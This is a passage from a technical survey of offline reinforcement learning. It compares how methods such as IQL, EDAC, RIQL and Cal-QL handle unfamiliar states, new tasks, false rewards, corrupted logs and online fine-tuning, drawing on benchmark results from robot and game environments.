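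*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that training only on logged actions is too conservative when the data miss the best actions. It proposes limiting both how far values generalise to new actions and how far bootstrapping spreads those values. OPEX keeps generalisation to new actions small through its step size and rules out any spread through bootstrapping.

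It is unclear how much of the gain comes from unfamiliar states. The IQL policies in this test were trained with advantage-weighted regression, which often makes poor use of the critic even in familiar states, so a gradient step could have improved them everywhere. Starting from a policy that already follows the critic's gradient would separate the two effects. Testing EDAC would also be informative, because a step along the gradient of its lowest critic score would apply the ensemble's penalty in the states the policy actually visits, where training never applies it.

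### Retraining on nearby logged data

*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) introduces GC-TTT, a method for policies that can receive any goal. GC-TTT retrains the policy during a run on data the policy has already seen, repeating the following steps until the run ends.

1. Find the logged trajectory segments that start close to the current state.
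2. Score each segment by the rewards along it plus the critic's value for its final state, given the current goal.
3. Keep the highest-scoring segments and train the policy on them for a few updates.
4. Act with the retrained policy for a fixed number of steps, then restore the original weights.

The table shows the success rate of a goal-reaching version of IQL that extracts its policy with DDPG+BC. The "play" datasets require stitching.

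| Task | IQL | IQL with GC-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze, expert | 50% | 60% |
| pointmaze, play | 21% | 38% |
| antmaze, expert | 64% | 85% |
| antmaze, play | 24% | 68% |
| humanoidmaze, expert | 32% | 56% |
| humanoidmaze, play | 10% | 49% |
| moving one cube | 74% | 75% |
| Average | 39% | 61% |

Both selection rules are necessary. In an ablation on the play datasets, training on random logged data did not help, and selecting only by closeness or only by score helped slightly. Larger networks using the same amount of computation at test time did not produce a comparable gain. GC-TTT slows the policy from about 190 decisions per second to a little over 10. Bagatella and colleagues also tuned the method's settings for each environment.

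These gains complicate the view that policies already perform nearly as well as they can in logged states. GC-TTT adds no data, and it has nothing to retrain on unless the log contains something close to the current state. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from a policy that had not fully learned what it could from the log about that state and goal. The combination of state and goal may still have been unfamiliar, which would reconcile this with Park and colleagues' findings.

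### New levels and new tasks

A new environment can make nearly every state unfamiliar. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. For each game, policies were trained on a million transitions from 200 levels and tested on 100 new levels. Behaviour cloning beat IQL, CQL and the other offline methods on the new levels, but all of these methods, including behaviour cloning, did worse than a policy trained online.

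Cloning beat offline reinforcement learning on expert data, as might be expected. It also won on a mixture of data from an expert and a half-trained agent with half the expert's score, where offline reinforcement learning should have an advantage. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on the same single level, the offline methods matched or beat cloning on mixed data in most games, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain why they did worse in the other tests.

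Cloning also did better on the 200 training levels, and on the mixed data, performance fell by a similar amount from training to new levels for all methods. IQL's main difficulty may therefore be learning from many levels at once, rather than transferring what it has learned, perhaps because a policy cannot always tell which level it is in. Suppose two levels show the same screen, and the logged action is left in the easy level, where it earns 10, and right in the hard one, where it earns 2. IQL would value left above right and favour it in both levels, even if going left is fatal in the hard one. Plain cloning would still go right half the time. Mediratta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

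More varied data helped every method tested. With the dataset fixed at a million transitions, drawing them from more levels, up to 100,000, substantially raised scores on new levels. Collecting ten million transitions from the same 200 levels raised those scores only slightly.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about cloning in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of agents on several tasks at once and tested them on new tasks with different maps or team sizes. All three methods in the table use the same network but different training objectives. Oryx is an offline method that keeps its Q-learning close to the data. A score of 1 equals the return of the online agent that produced the task's data.

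| Environment | Cloning | CQL | Oryx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot warehouse | 0.415 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| Foraging | 0.797 | 0.562 | 0.803 |
| Connecting points on a grid | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.852 |
| Simulated combat | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All test tasks | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.752 |

An offline reinforcement learning method performs best in every environment, but not always the same one, and CQL does worse than behavior cloning overall. The leads are clear in the warehouse and on the grid, but smaller than the standard errors in foraging and combat. The comparison does not include IQL or a critic ensemble.

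Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the disagreement to data quality, saying that Mediratta and colleagues used only expert data. But Mediratta and colleagues also used mixed Procgen data, and cloning won there too. Differences in the data could still explain the disagreement. The multi-agent logs cover the whole training history of an online agent, while the Procgen mixture averaged about three quarters of the expert's return. The warehouse, where cloning did worst, also had the most varied data. Hidaoui and colleagues also changed how the critics learn, to keep tasks with different reward scales from interfering with one another, and this may have fixed a problem that held back the offline methods on Procgen.

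Both groups agree about variety. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the score on new tasks by 1.3 in foraging and by 5.4 in the warehouse, while more transitions from the same tasks did little. Hidaoui and colleagues prove a bound that fits this pattern:

shortfall on a new task ≤ ε + 2Ld

Here ε is the largest shortfall on any training task, d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L is the most a policy's return can change per unit of that distance. The proof first runs the new task's best policy on the nearest training task, which changes its return by at most Ld. The trained policy's return on that training task is within ε of the best policy's, and running the trained policy on the new task instead lowers its return by at most another Ld. Caution settings such as τ and η can affect only ε. More data from the same tasks can also affect only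 ε, whereas a new training task can reduce d.

### When uneven data make pessimism uneven

*Generalization in offline RL* argues that, in a new environment, the pattern of a critic's pessimism matters more than the amount. Its test case is a two-jointed arm whose shoulder is fixed at some point on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the task, so the same joint torques are right at every shoulder position. A good policy should have this symmetry, but a log may contain expert behaviour at one position and poor behaviour at another. A pessimistic critic will then lower an action's score at one position and not at the other, and a network trained on these scores can learn that the right action depends on the shoulder position.

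The main theorem concerns a very wide network that reproduces a given set of pessimistic scores at a few training states. If the scores are the same in rotated copies of a state, and the best action outscores every wrong one by a sufficient margin, then with high probability the network acts optimally at all new states. The required margin depends on the network, the training states and the true values, but not on how far the scores lie below the truth. A companion theorem shows that in some problems, mildly pessimistic scores without this symmetry give perfect behaviour in training but guarantee poor behaviour at new states, while far more pessimistic symmetric scores succeed.

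Ordinary networks showed the same pattern when trained on constructed scores at four positions 90 degrees apart. The largest possible return is about 1.

| Largest penalty | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric scores, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric scores, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric scores, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
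| Asymmetric scores, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

With a penalty of 1, both networks perform perfectly at the training positions, but the asymmetric one loses almost a third of its return at new positions, so the difference would not have shown up in tests at the training positions alone.

The IQL experiment is harder because the log comes from a single shoulder position, but the arm must work at every position. One remedy adds rotated copies of the observations to the policy's training data. Another adds a consistency loss, which penalises the policy for giving different outputs on an observation and its rotated copy.

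| Data from one position | Plain IQL | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Plain IQL loses about half of the possible return even with expert data. The consistency loss helps most when the data are mixed or poor. These results support enforcing symmetry, but they are weaker evidence about pessimism, because the consistency loss and the augmentation both act only on the policy. Applying the augmentation to IQL's critic as well brought no further benefit. Both remedies also require knowing the symmetry in advance. That is easy for a rotating arm, but for most tasks in this field nobody can list the changes that should leave the right action unchanged.

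### Pushes, changed dynamics and faulty sensors

Some methods train the policy to return to familiar states. One is density-aware safety perception (DASP), from *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026).

1. Train a model on the log to predict the next state from a state and an action, and to estimate how common that next state is in the data.
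2. Add random noise to a logged state s to create an unfamiliar state ŝ.
3. Train the actor to choose high-scoring actions in s and, with weight α, actions in ŝ that lead to well-covered states.

In the lane example, the noise would create training states beyond 0.1 metres, where steering back towards the line leads to better-covered states. The coverage score stops rising above a threshold, so it does not push the actor towards the most common state. The weight α still needs tuning, since DASP scored 70.4 on halfcheetah-medium at α = 0.1 and 51.6 at α = 100.

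Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by pushing simulated robots. The table gives scores without pushes and with the largest pushes, for policies trained on the medium datasets. SDC and OSR-10 are earlier state-correction methods, and RORL is a critic-ensemble method that also smooths its values and policy around logged states.

| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.8 → 35.4 | 47.1 → 34.0 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 70.4 → 54.6 |
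| Hopper | 104.8 → 82.1 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 108.6 → 89.5 |
| Walker2d | 102.4 → 71.8 | 81.1 → 65.3 | 102.0 → 88.6 | 108.6 → 89.1 |

RORL almost matched OSR-10 without pushes, but with them it lost the largest share of its score on all three robots, up to 47% on HalfCheetah. A policy can therefore score well on the benchmark and still recover badly. By these scores DASP lost 22%, 18% and 18%, although Jiang and colleagues report losses two to four points smaller, which do not match their own results. OSR-10 lost a smaller share than DASP on Hopper and Walker2d, so DASP is not clearly better at recovering. RORL's losses suggest that an ensemble is not enough, but the push tests did not include IQL or EDAC, so they do not show how plain EDAC would respond.

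A worn motor or a steady side wind affects every step, whereas a push moves the robot once and then the familiar dynamics resume. In the lane example, a wind that moves the vehicle 0.03 metres per step has the same effect as the action error of 0.03, so even a perfect copy of the driver would leave the logged range in five steps. DASP's model would be less reliable in this wind, because it learned to predict the next state from data recorded without it.

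Hidaoui and colleagues' analysis also shows how much a small change in dynamics could cost. If the rewards stay the same and lie between 0 and 1, a fixed policy's return changes by at most

γΔ/(1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest change in the probability of any set of next states. At γ = 0.99, a change of one part in a thousand could cost 9.9 out of a maximum return of 100. At one part in a hundred the bound is 99, which guarantees almost nothing. In a noiseless simulator even a slightly weaker motor makes Δ equal to 1, because the old next state never occurs. Real losses may be far smaller, but limiting them takes knowledge of how the particular system responds, which neither IQL's expectile nor EDAC's penalty supplies.

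Faulty observations need a different response from pushes. DASP treats its noisy state as the robot's true position and trains the actor to correct it. If the position is fine and the sensor is wrong, the same correction moves the robot away from where it should be. If the vehicle's sensor always reads 0.2 metres too far to the right and the policy follows the reading perfectly, the vehicle moves left until the sensor reads zero. It settles 0.2 metres to the left of the line, outside the logged data. Its reading is now the most common one in the data, so neither a density estimate nor critic disagreement would reveal the problem. Detecting the offset would require an independent measurement of the vehicle's position.

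## What the safeguards do when the logged rewards or transitions are false

A constant sensor offset does more damage if it was present during data collection, because the log is then false. IQL and the ensemble methods both keep the policy close to the logged data, and neither can check whether those data are accurate. The harm depends on which part of the log is false. Policies have learned to run well from rewards with the wrong sign, but noise in 30% of the recorded next states reduces IQL on Hopper to the level of a random policy.

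### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on D4RL logs after replacing every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On hopper-medium, the ATAC algorithm scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with negated rewards. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3, so ATAC did more than copy the log.

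The explanation has two parts, the survival instinct and positive data bias. The survival instinct is a pessimistic algorithm's incentive to stay within the data over the long term. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms, if they are pessimistic enough, approximately solve a constrained problem, which is to maximise the return under the logged reward while visiting only state-action pairs in the log. Positive data bias means that policies which stay within the data also do well at the true task. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of false rewards if, for every reward in the set, every solution of the constrained problem comes within ε of the best true return. Data from an optimal policy have an infinite bias, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Mediocre data can also have a large bias if failed episodes end early.

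Suppose a robot earns a true reward of 1 per step, and the log records a reward of r per step. The log contains a steady walk that continues indefinitely and a lunge that ends in a fall after five steps, where the record stops. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about whatever follows. If the worst is −200, the lowest target that the ATAC runs allowed for rewards of this size, then at γ = 0.99 the walk is worth 100r and the lunge is worth 4.9r − 190.2.

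| Logged reward per step | Steady walk | Lunge and fall |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (true) | 100 | −185.3 |
| 0.5 (average of the random rewards) | 50 | −187.7 |
| 0 | 0 | −190.2 |
| −1 (negated) | −100 | −195.1 |

The walk scores higher than the lunge every time because its record is longer. Behaviour cloning does not account for what happens after an action, so it would lunge as often as in the log. But if the log also contained a slow shuffle that never fell, the shuffle would score the same as the walk under zero rewards and higher under negated rewards.

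The example also depends on how the log records the fall. If the log marks the fall as the end of the episode, with no rewards afterwards, then under negated rewards the lunge is worth −4.9 and the walk −100, so the robot does better to fall at once. For this reason, Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the Hopper and Walker2d logs before training on false rewards.

### Locomotion, manipulation and safety

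The experiments covered about 16,000 agents trained with five algorithms, which did not include SAC-N or EDAC. PSPI, like ATAC, provably has the survival instinct. The decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions from the recent history and a target return. The scores in the table are averages over the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, on which behaviour cloning averaged 55.

| Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
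|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 80 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PSPI | 82 | 82 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Decision transformer | 71 | – | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| IQL | 71 | 33 | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| CQL | 73 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 40 |

The second column suggests that IQL lost a third of its score because the falls were deleted, rather than because the rewards were false. Deleting the falls cut its average from 71 to 33 even with true rewards, and on the same transitions it scored higher with false rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that the critic becomes unstable without a signal that the episode has ended. IQL also has no penalty for continuing past the end of a record, so nothing in its losses replaces the missing falls.

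All these scores are somewhat inflated. For each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism (except in the decision transformer, which has none) using the true score in the simulator, which someone with only a false reward would not have.

HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so staying within the data does not favour a fast gait. Its medium-expert log mixes a fast gait with a mediocre one. With true rewards, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL scored between 75 and 95. With negated rewards, they stayed within the data but chose its worst behaviour, scoring between 37 and 43, about the level of the mediocre gait. Robustness to false rewards also weakened on logs with many kinds of behaviour. On hopper-medium-replay, negating the rewards cut ATAC's score from 101.5 to 48.1 and IQL's from 61.0 to 3.5.

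Li and colleagues also ran 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Each log held 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of noisy versions of it. Failed runs stopped after 500 steps, while successful runs counted as lasting forever, which again favours good behaviour. The table shows the average success rate on goals that were not in the logs.

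| Algorithm | True rewards | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| Decision transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |

Behaviour cloning succeeded in 71% of attempts, so even the true reward added almost nothing on average. Negated rewards are the hardest test here because they give long failed runs high returns, which only strong pessimism can offset. On peg insertion, negating the rewards cut IQL's success rate from 60% to 11%, while ATAC's rose from 82% to 92%.

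The safety experiment kept the true rewards but deleted every transition that had incurred a safety cost. ATAC then stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 datasets, and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each dataset, which trained on the full log with its cost labels, stayed within the limit on seven. ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit on the four tasks that involve circling. Staying within safe data can therefore replace an explicit safety constraint on some tasks, although someone still has to label the unsafe transitions.

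### What a good score says about the reward

These results are reassuring for anyone with a doubtful reward function, because a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can do well despite a bad reward if the data have a positive bias. They also weaken benchmark scores as evidence that an algorithm learned from the reward. IQL scored 69% on the robot-arm tasks when trained with the reward and 70% when trained without any.

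Li and colleagues therefore suggest retraining on false rewards as a control, and they estimate a dataset's bias as

J\* / (J\* − J_worst)

where J\* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained on false rewards. If J\* corresponds to a score of 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. A high score on the second dataset is much better evidence that an algorithm used the reward.

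Data can also be biased against what the user wants. If every logged run avoids the best behaviour, correct rewards will not recover it. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards cannot easily remove a social prejudice from recorded decisions. They also argue that diverse data can hurt when the reward is poor, which conflicts with the advice to collect broad data so that fewer states are unfamiliar to the policy. Whether to collect broad data depends on whether the reward or the coverage is less trustworthy.

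### Falsifying 30% of the log

False transitions are more harmful than false rewards. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) falsified one element in 30% of the transitions in the medium-replay logs, then tested the policies in a clean simulator. It shifted each dimension of a state, action or next state by up to one standard deviation, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. The table shows results averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. MSG is the ensemble method with independent targets, and RIQL is a repaired version of IQL.

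| Falsified element | Behaviour cloning | IQL | EDAC | MSG | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21.5 | 33.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 39.4 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 63.3 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 72.7 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 59.1 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 70.5 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 18.6 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 57.6 |
| Average | 23.7 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 60.0 |
| Average loss against clean data | 0.4% | 31.2% | 68.5% | 61.5% | 17.0% |

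EDAC beats IQL only when the logged actions are false. A likely reason is that EDAC computes its targets from the logged reward and next state, which are still true, and takes the next action from its policy, whereas IQL copies the logged actions, including their noise. When the states, rewards or next states are false, the ensembles do worse than plain imitation. On Walker2d, falsifying 10% of the log was enough to hurt them badly.

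Two differences between the experiments may explain why EDAC collapsed under false rewards despite the survival instinct. Yang and colleagues used random rewards up to 30 times as large as those Li and colleagues used, because small random errors in the reward tended to do little damage. The medium-replay logs also have little positive bias. IQL's tolerance of false rewards has limits too. In the medium and large AntMaze tasks, with 20% of the log falsified, IQL averaged 49.0 with false actions but only 5.6 with false rewards, which outweigh the single reward at the goal.

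Deliberate attacks did more damage than random noise. For the attacks, Yang and colleagues searched for false states, actions and next states to which a trained EDAC critic gave the lowest values, and flipped the sign of rewards. IQL's average fell to 33.1 and EDAC's to 21.7, while RIQL scored 56.2.

### Why imitation helps and false next states hurt

Yang and colleagues credit weighted imitation for IQL's robustness to corrupted data. When they kept IQL's critic but trained the policy to maximise the critic's scores directly, performance fell almost to zero. The ablation does not isolate the effect of corruption, because all the reported runs used corrupted data, and a policy trained without imitation can exploit a critic's errors even when the data is clean.

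Their theorem bounds the return that IQL loses to corruption, apart from ordinary imitation error, by

2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest reward, M measures coverage and is at least 1, N is the number of transitions and ζ adds up the corruption. The loss therefore vanishes if the corruption grows more slowly than the log. At γ = 0.99, however, the bound exceeds the largest possible return once one transition in 80,000 has a reward that is wrong by R_max. The theorem also assumes that IQL already knows the optimal values, so it covers only the imitation step and says little about logs that are 30% false.

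False next states distort the critic's value estimates. IQL's critic is trained to predict r + γV(s′), and a falsified s′ may be a combination of joint angles that the robot never had, so V(s′) is an extrapolation. Yang and colleagues found that the resulting targets are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Squared error gives those extremes great influence. If nine targets for an action are 10 and one is −500, the fitted value is their mean, −41.

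RIQL changes three things in IQL.

1. It rescales the states and next states by their mean and standard deviation in the log.
2. It replaces the squared error in the Q-loss with the Huber loss, which is x²/(2δ) for errors up to δ and |x| − δ/2 beyond, so a distant outlier pulls no harder than a near one. In the example, with δ = 1, the fitted value is 9.9.
3. It trains three or five critics and uses a low quantile of their scores, where IQL takes the lower of two. With five critics and a quantile of 0.25, this is the second-lowest score.

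The third change keeps a useful side effect of IQL's two critics. The critics' estimates differ more on randomly corrupted transitions, so using a low estimate reduces those transitions' influence on the policy. But when next states are false, repeatedly taking the minimum lowers the value estimates without limit, and a single critic does better. In the ablation with all four elements corrupted, the Huber loss contributed most.

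RIQL takes about 6% longer to train than IQL. Yang and colleagues tuned RIQL separately for each robot and type of corruption but kept one setting for IQL throughout, so the comparison favours RIQL. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as the rise from 17.7 to 78.2 on Walker2d with false next states.

### How every critic can agree on a falsehood

The critics disagree more about corrupted transitions because the noise is random, so a consistent error produces no extra disagreement. Suppose an action is worth −20, but a faulty label records it as +10 every time. Each critic fits the records, so each converges on +10, whatever its starting weights. If the label is wrong in only 30% of the records, they all converge on −11. Independent targets do not help, because the false reward enters every critic's target.

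More false records for an action lower the critic ensemble's uncertainty about it. In the idealised linear case, that uncertainty depends on how many records the action has, not on the rewards in them, so ninety-nine false records reduce it as much as ninety-nine true ones. SAC-N and EDAC penalise actions with little data, so an action with many false records receives little penalty. This failure is separate from the correlated errors that critics make about actions missing from the log.

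IQL learns the same false value and gives the action a large imitation weight. The damage is more limited in one respect, since IQL can favour only logged actions, while an ensemble's actor can also choose unlogged actions with inflated scores. Yang and colleagues chose the corrupted transitions at random, so their results do not measure how either method performs under a consistent error. Such errors are realistic, because a miscalibrated sensor or routinely late charting of treatments at a hospital distorts many records in the same way.

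### Repairs since RIQL

One approach is to train the networks with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that adding it to IQL improved scores at every tested level of random state corruption on halfcheetah-medium-replay, the only dataset in that comparison.

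Another approach is to repair the log. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) builds on the decision transformer and corrects suspect data during training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, point out that this method corrects actions and rewards, but that states are harder to correct because they have many dimensions. They first tried deleting the corrupted records. Even when they knew exactly which records to delete, IQL and RIQL did not fully recover, especially when only a tenth of the log was available. Deletion removes many transitions because each state belongs to two of them. If 30% of the states in a trajectory are false, only 49% of its transitions have both states intact.

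ADG instead trains a diffusion model on short stretches of the corrupted log and flags records in which the model detects a lot of noise. A second diffusion model, trained on the remaining records, then reconstructs the flagged ones. For methods such as IQL, this worked about as well as deleting exactly the corrupted records. But the detector learns what is normal from the log itself, so it could miss a consistent error.

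Noisy behaviour is a different problem from a false log. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection, so the log still accurately recorded what happened. Its method, DriftQL, beat ReBRAC at every noise level on a cube-moving task, but in a large AntMaze it did so only at 40% noise.

RIQL's repair also has a side effect. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that training on corrupted data makes IQL's policy heavy-tailed, so that it gives too much probability to extreme actions, and that RIQL's policy has even heavier tails. Heavy tails matter little while the policy always takes its most probable action, but they become a problem once it has to explore.

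## What happens when the policy goes on learning after deployment

In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, a policy trained offline goes on learning after deployment, in a stage called fine-tuning. The policy has to explore during this stage to keep learning. Performance often falls as soon as fine-tuning starts, sometimes to zero, and some policies never recover. This happens even though real results can now correct the critic, which should stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors.

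When learning continues after deployment, the new data come from the learned policy instead of the behaviour policy, so the critic must fit states and actions whose values it had only extrapolated. It also uses real returns to update values that offline training deliberately kept low. Settings that were prudent offline, such as a large ensemble or a strong pull towards logged actions, now keep the agent from trying new actions.

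### Early collapse and slow improvement

Suppose the pretrained policy's action in some state leads to a reward of 8 much later, but a pessimistic critic scores it at 1 and every other action lower. These scores do no harm while they rank the actions correctly. Then the agent explores and tries an action that gives an immediate reward of 3, and training raises that action's score towards 3. Once the score passes 1, the actor shifts towards this worse action. More experience will eventually raise the better action's score to 8, but slowly, because its training target includes the scores of later states, which are still too low.

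*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in CQL. When fine-tuning began, CQL's Q-values jumped towards their true scale and its success rate fell, recovering only as the values finished adjusting.

Removing the pessimism before fine-tuning brings back critic exploitation. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) fine-tuned the same policy once with a pessimistically trained critic and once with a critic trained without pessimism. On medium-expert data, fine-tuning with the non-pessimistic critic ruined the good initial policy, and average return fell to zero at one point. On random data, which cover the actions well, the two critics did about equally well.

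Keeping the pessimism during fine-tuning can slow improvement. *ENOTO* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that, across nine locomotion datasets, CQL stayed stable during fine-tuning but improved slowly, while switching from CQL to ordinary SAC made performance drop. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) removed CQL's penalty during fine-tuning on four tasks, and final performance on all four was at least as good as with the penalty.

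*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) measures a collapse as (min(p₁, p₂, …) − p₀)/p₀, where p₀ is the performance before fine-tuning and p₁, p₂, … are the results during it. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives −75%. Using the minimum exaggerates losses when each result is noisy. If a policy's true success rate stays at 80% and researchers test it 20 times on ten episodes each, there is almost an even chance that at least one test shows 50% or less. Cumulative regret avoids this problem by averaging the results. For tasks that either succeed or fail, it is 1 minus the average success rate during fine-tuning, so it ranges from 0 (every attempt succeeds) to 1 (every attempt fails).

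### IQL after a million online steps

Kostrikov and colleagues fine-tuned IQL for a million online steps, adding the new transitions to the original dataset. Its total score on AntMaze rose from 370.1 to 473.7, with gains in all six mazes. CQL's total rose from 151.5 to 231.1, but nearly all of the gain came in the two smallest mazes, and its score fell to zero in three of the other four. On three Adroit tasks, IQL's total rose from 38.1 to 124.0, while CQL's fell from 31.5 to 9.9.

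Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that their CQL runs started well below the published scores and that they could not fix this. Later results suggest that this weak start determined the outcome of the comparison. The table shows average scores before and after fine-tuning in the two medium and two large mazes.

| Experiments by | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Kostrikov and colleagues | 52.1 → 73.4 | 12.0 → 8.1 |
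| Nakamoto and colleagues | 55.8 → 74.0 | 46.5 → 89.8 |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 50.3 → 77.7 | 46.7 → 93.8 |

IQL's results agree closely across the three groups, but CQL's do not. With a working version of CQL, IQL starts ahead but finishes about 16 points behind CQL, which reverses the 2021 ranking.

Tarasov and colleagues also compared several methods in the CORL library, with a million offline updates followed by a million online steps. Cal-QL is a variant of CQL designed for fine-tuning. The Adroit tasks use the "cloned" datasets.

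| Method | AntMaze score | AntMaze regret | Adroit score | Adroit regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 56.3 → 78.5 | 0.24 | 21.7 → 45.0 | 0.71 |
| CQL | 48.4 → 95.6 | 0.11 | −0.7 → 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Cal-QL | 53.0 → 97.3 | 0.07 | −0.8 → −0.8 | 0.99 |
| ReBRAC | 80.0 → 78.9 | 0.10 | 20.3 → 93.0 | 0.32 |
| AWAC | 18.1 → 16.5 | 0.82 | 22.8 → 21.8 | 0.86 |

IQL improves on both groups of tasks but leads on neither. ReBRAC has the best overall average, but it can fail late in fine-tuning. In the smallest maze, its average fell from 98.0 to 74.8, with a standard deviation of 49 over four runs, so one run must have ended near zero. Judging by the regret figures for that maze, the same run succeeded in about 60% of attempts over all of fine-tuning, so it must have worked for a long time before it collapsed.

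Much of IQL's steadiness comes from weighted imitation, in which the policy learns only by copying recorded actions. If the log starts with a million transitions, the first 10,000 online steps supply only about 1% of the actions the policy can copy.

The same mechanism limits the gain, because a better action has to occur by chance before IQL can copy it. If the agent's actions vary around the policy's mean with standard deviation σ, and the advantage rises by g per unit in some direction, weighting the actions by exp(β × advantage) shifts their mean by βgσ² in that direction. On Adroit, Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 3 and exploration noise of 0.03. If that noise is the only variation and g = 1, each round of collecting data and refitting moves the policy by 0.0027, even without old data to slow it, so moving half a unit would take about 185 rounds. The expectile adds further delay, because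 a good action barely raises V while it is still rare in the buffer.

IQL does not always stay steady during fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), its performance on Hopper dropped drastically at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level after a million steps. The study's main experiments fine-tuned for at most 450,000 steps, which may be too few for the policy to recover.

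### Fine-tuning a critic ensemble

There is little direct evidence on how SAC-N and EDAC behave under fine-tuning. CORL's fine-tuning tests leave both out, and the studies that do fine-tune them also change the algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues came closest by pretraining CQL with N critics, then removing the CQL penalty and continuing online with SAC-N. The early drop in performance disappeared, and the policy learned faster than CQL did. It still improved more slowly than standard online algorithms, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to taking the minimum over all N critics. Averaging the critics instead did poorly. The best results came from taking the lower score in every possible pair of critics and averaging over the pairs. With ten critics and normally distributed scores, the full minimum is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, while the pairwise version is only 0.56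 below. Some pessimism was therefore still useful online, but much less of it than offline.

An ensemble has an advantage over a fixed penalty because it becomes less pessimistic where data arrive. In the idealised linear case, trying an unseen action three times halves the critics' disagreement about it. Neggatu and colleagues saw this effect in practice with a method that switches between an ensemble policy and a clone. As online data came in, the critics' variance fell and the agent relied less on the clone, without a schedule set by hand. This helped prevent an initial drop in performance. But an actor trained on the critics' lowest score avoids actions on which they disagree, so those actions may never get the data that would reduce the disagreement.

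*A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) modified EDAC by adding noise to the critics' targets and updating the critics more often per online step. The original EDAC ranked Q-values less accurately during fine-tuning in every environment tested. Without the added noise, results varied between runs by up to a third of the average score. Most of this evidence comes from locomotion, where SAC-N and EDAC already do well offline, so it does not show whether fine-tuning could make them succeed in AntMaze.

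### Calibrating pessimistic values

Cal-QL tries to keep pessimistic values on the scale of real returns. CQL's penalty, the average score of the policy's actions minus that of the logged actions, pushes the policy's scores down with no lower limit. Cal-QL replaces the first part with the average of

max(Q(s,a), V^μ(s))

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy μ, normally the behaviour policy, estimated from the returns in the log. Once a score falls below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops pushing. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if its average score for the policy's actions is at least V^μ(s) in every logged state.

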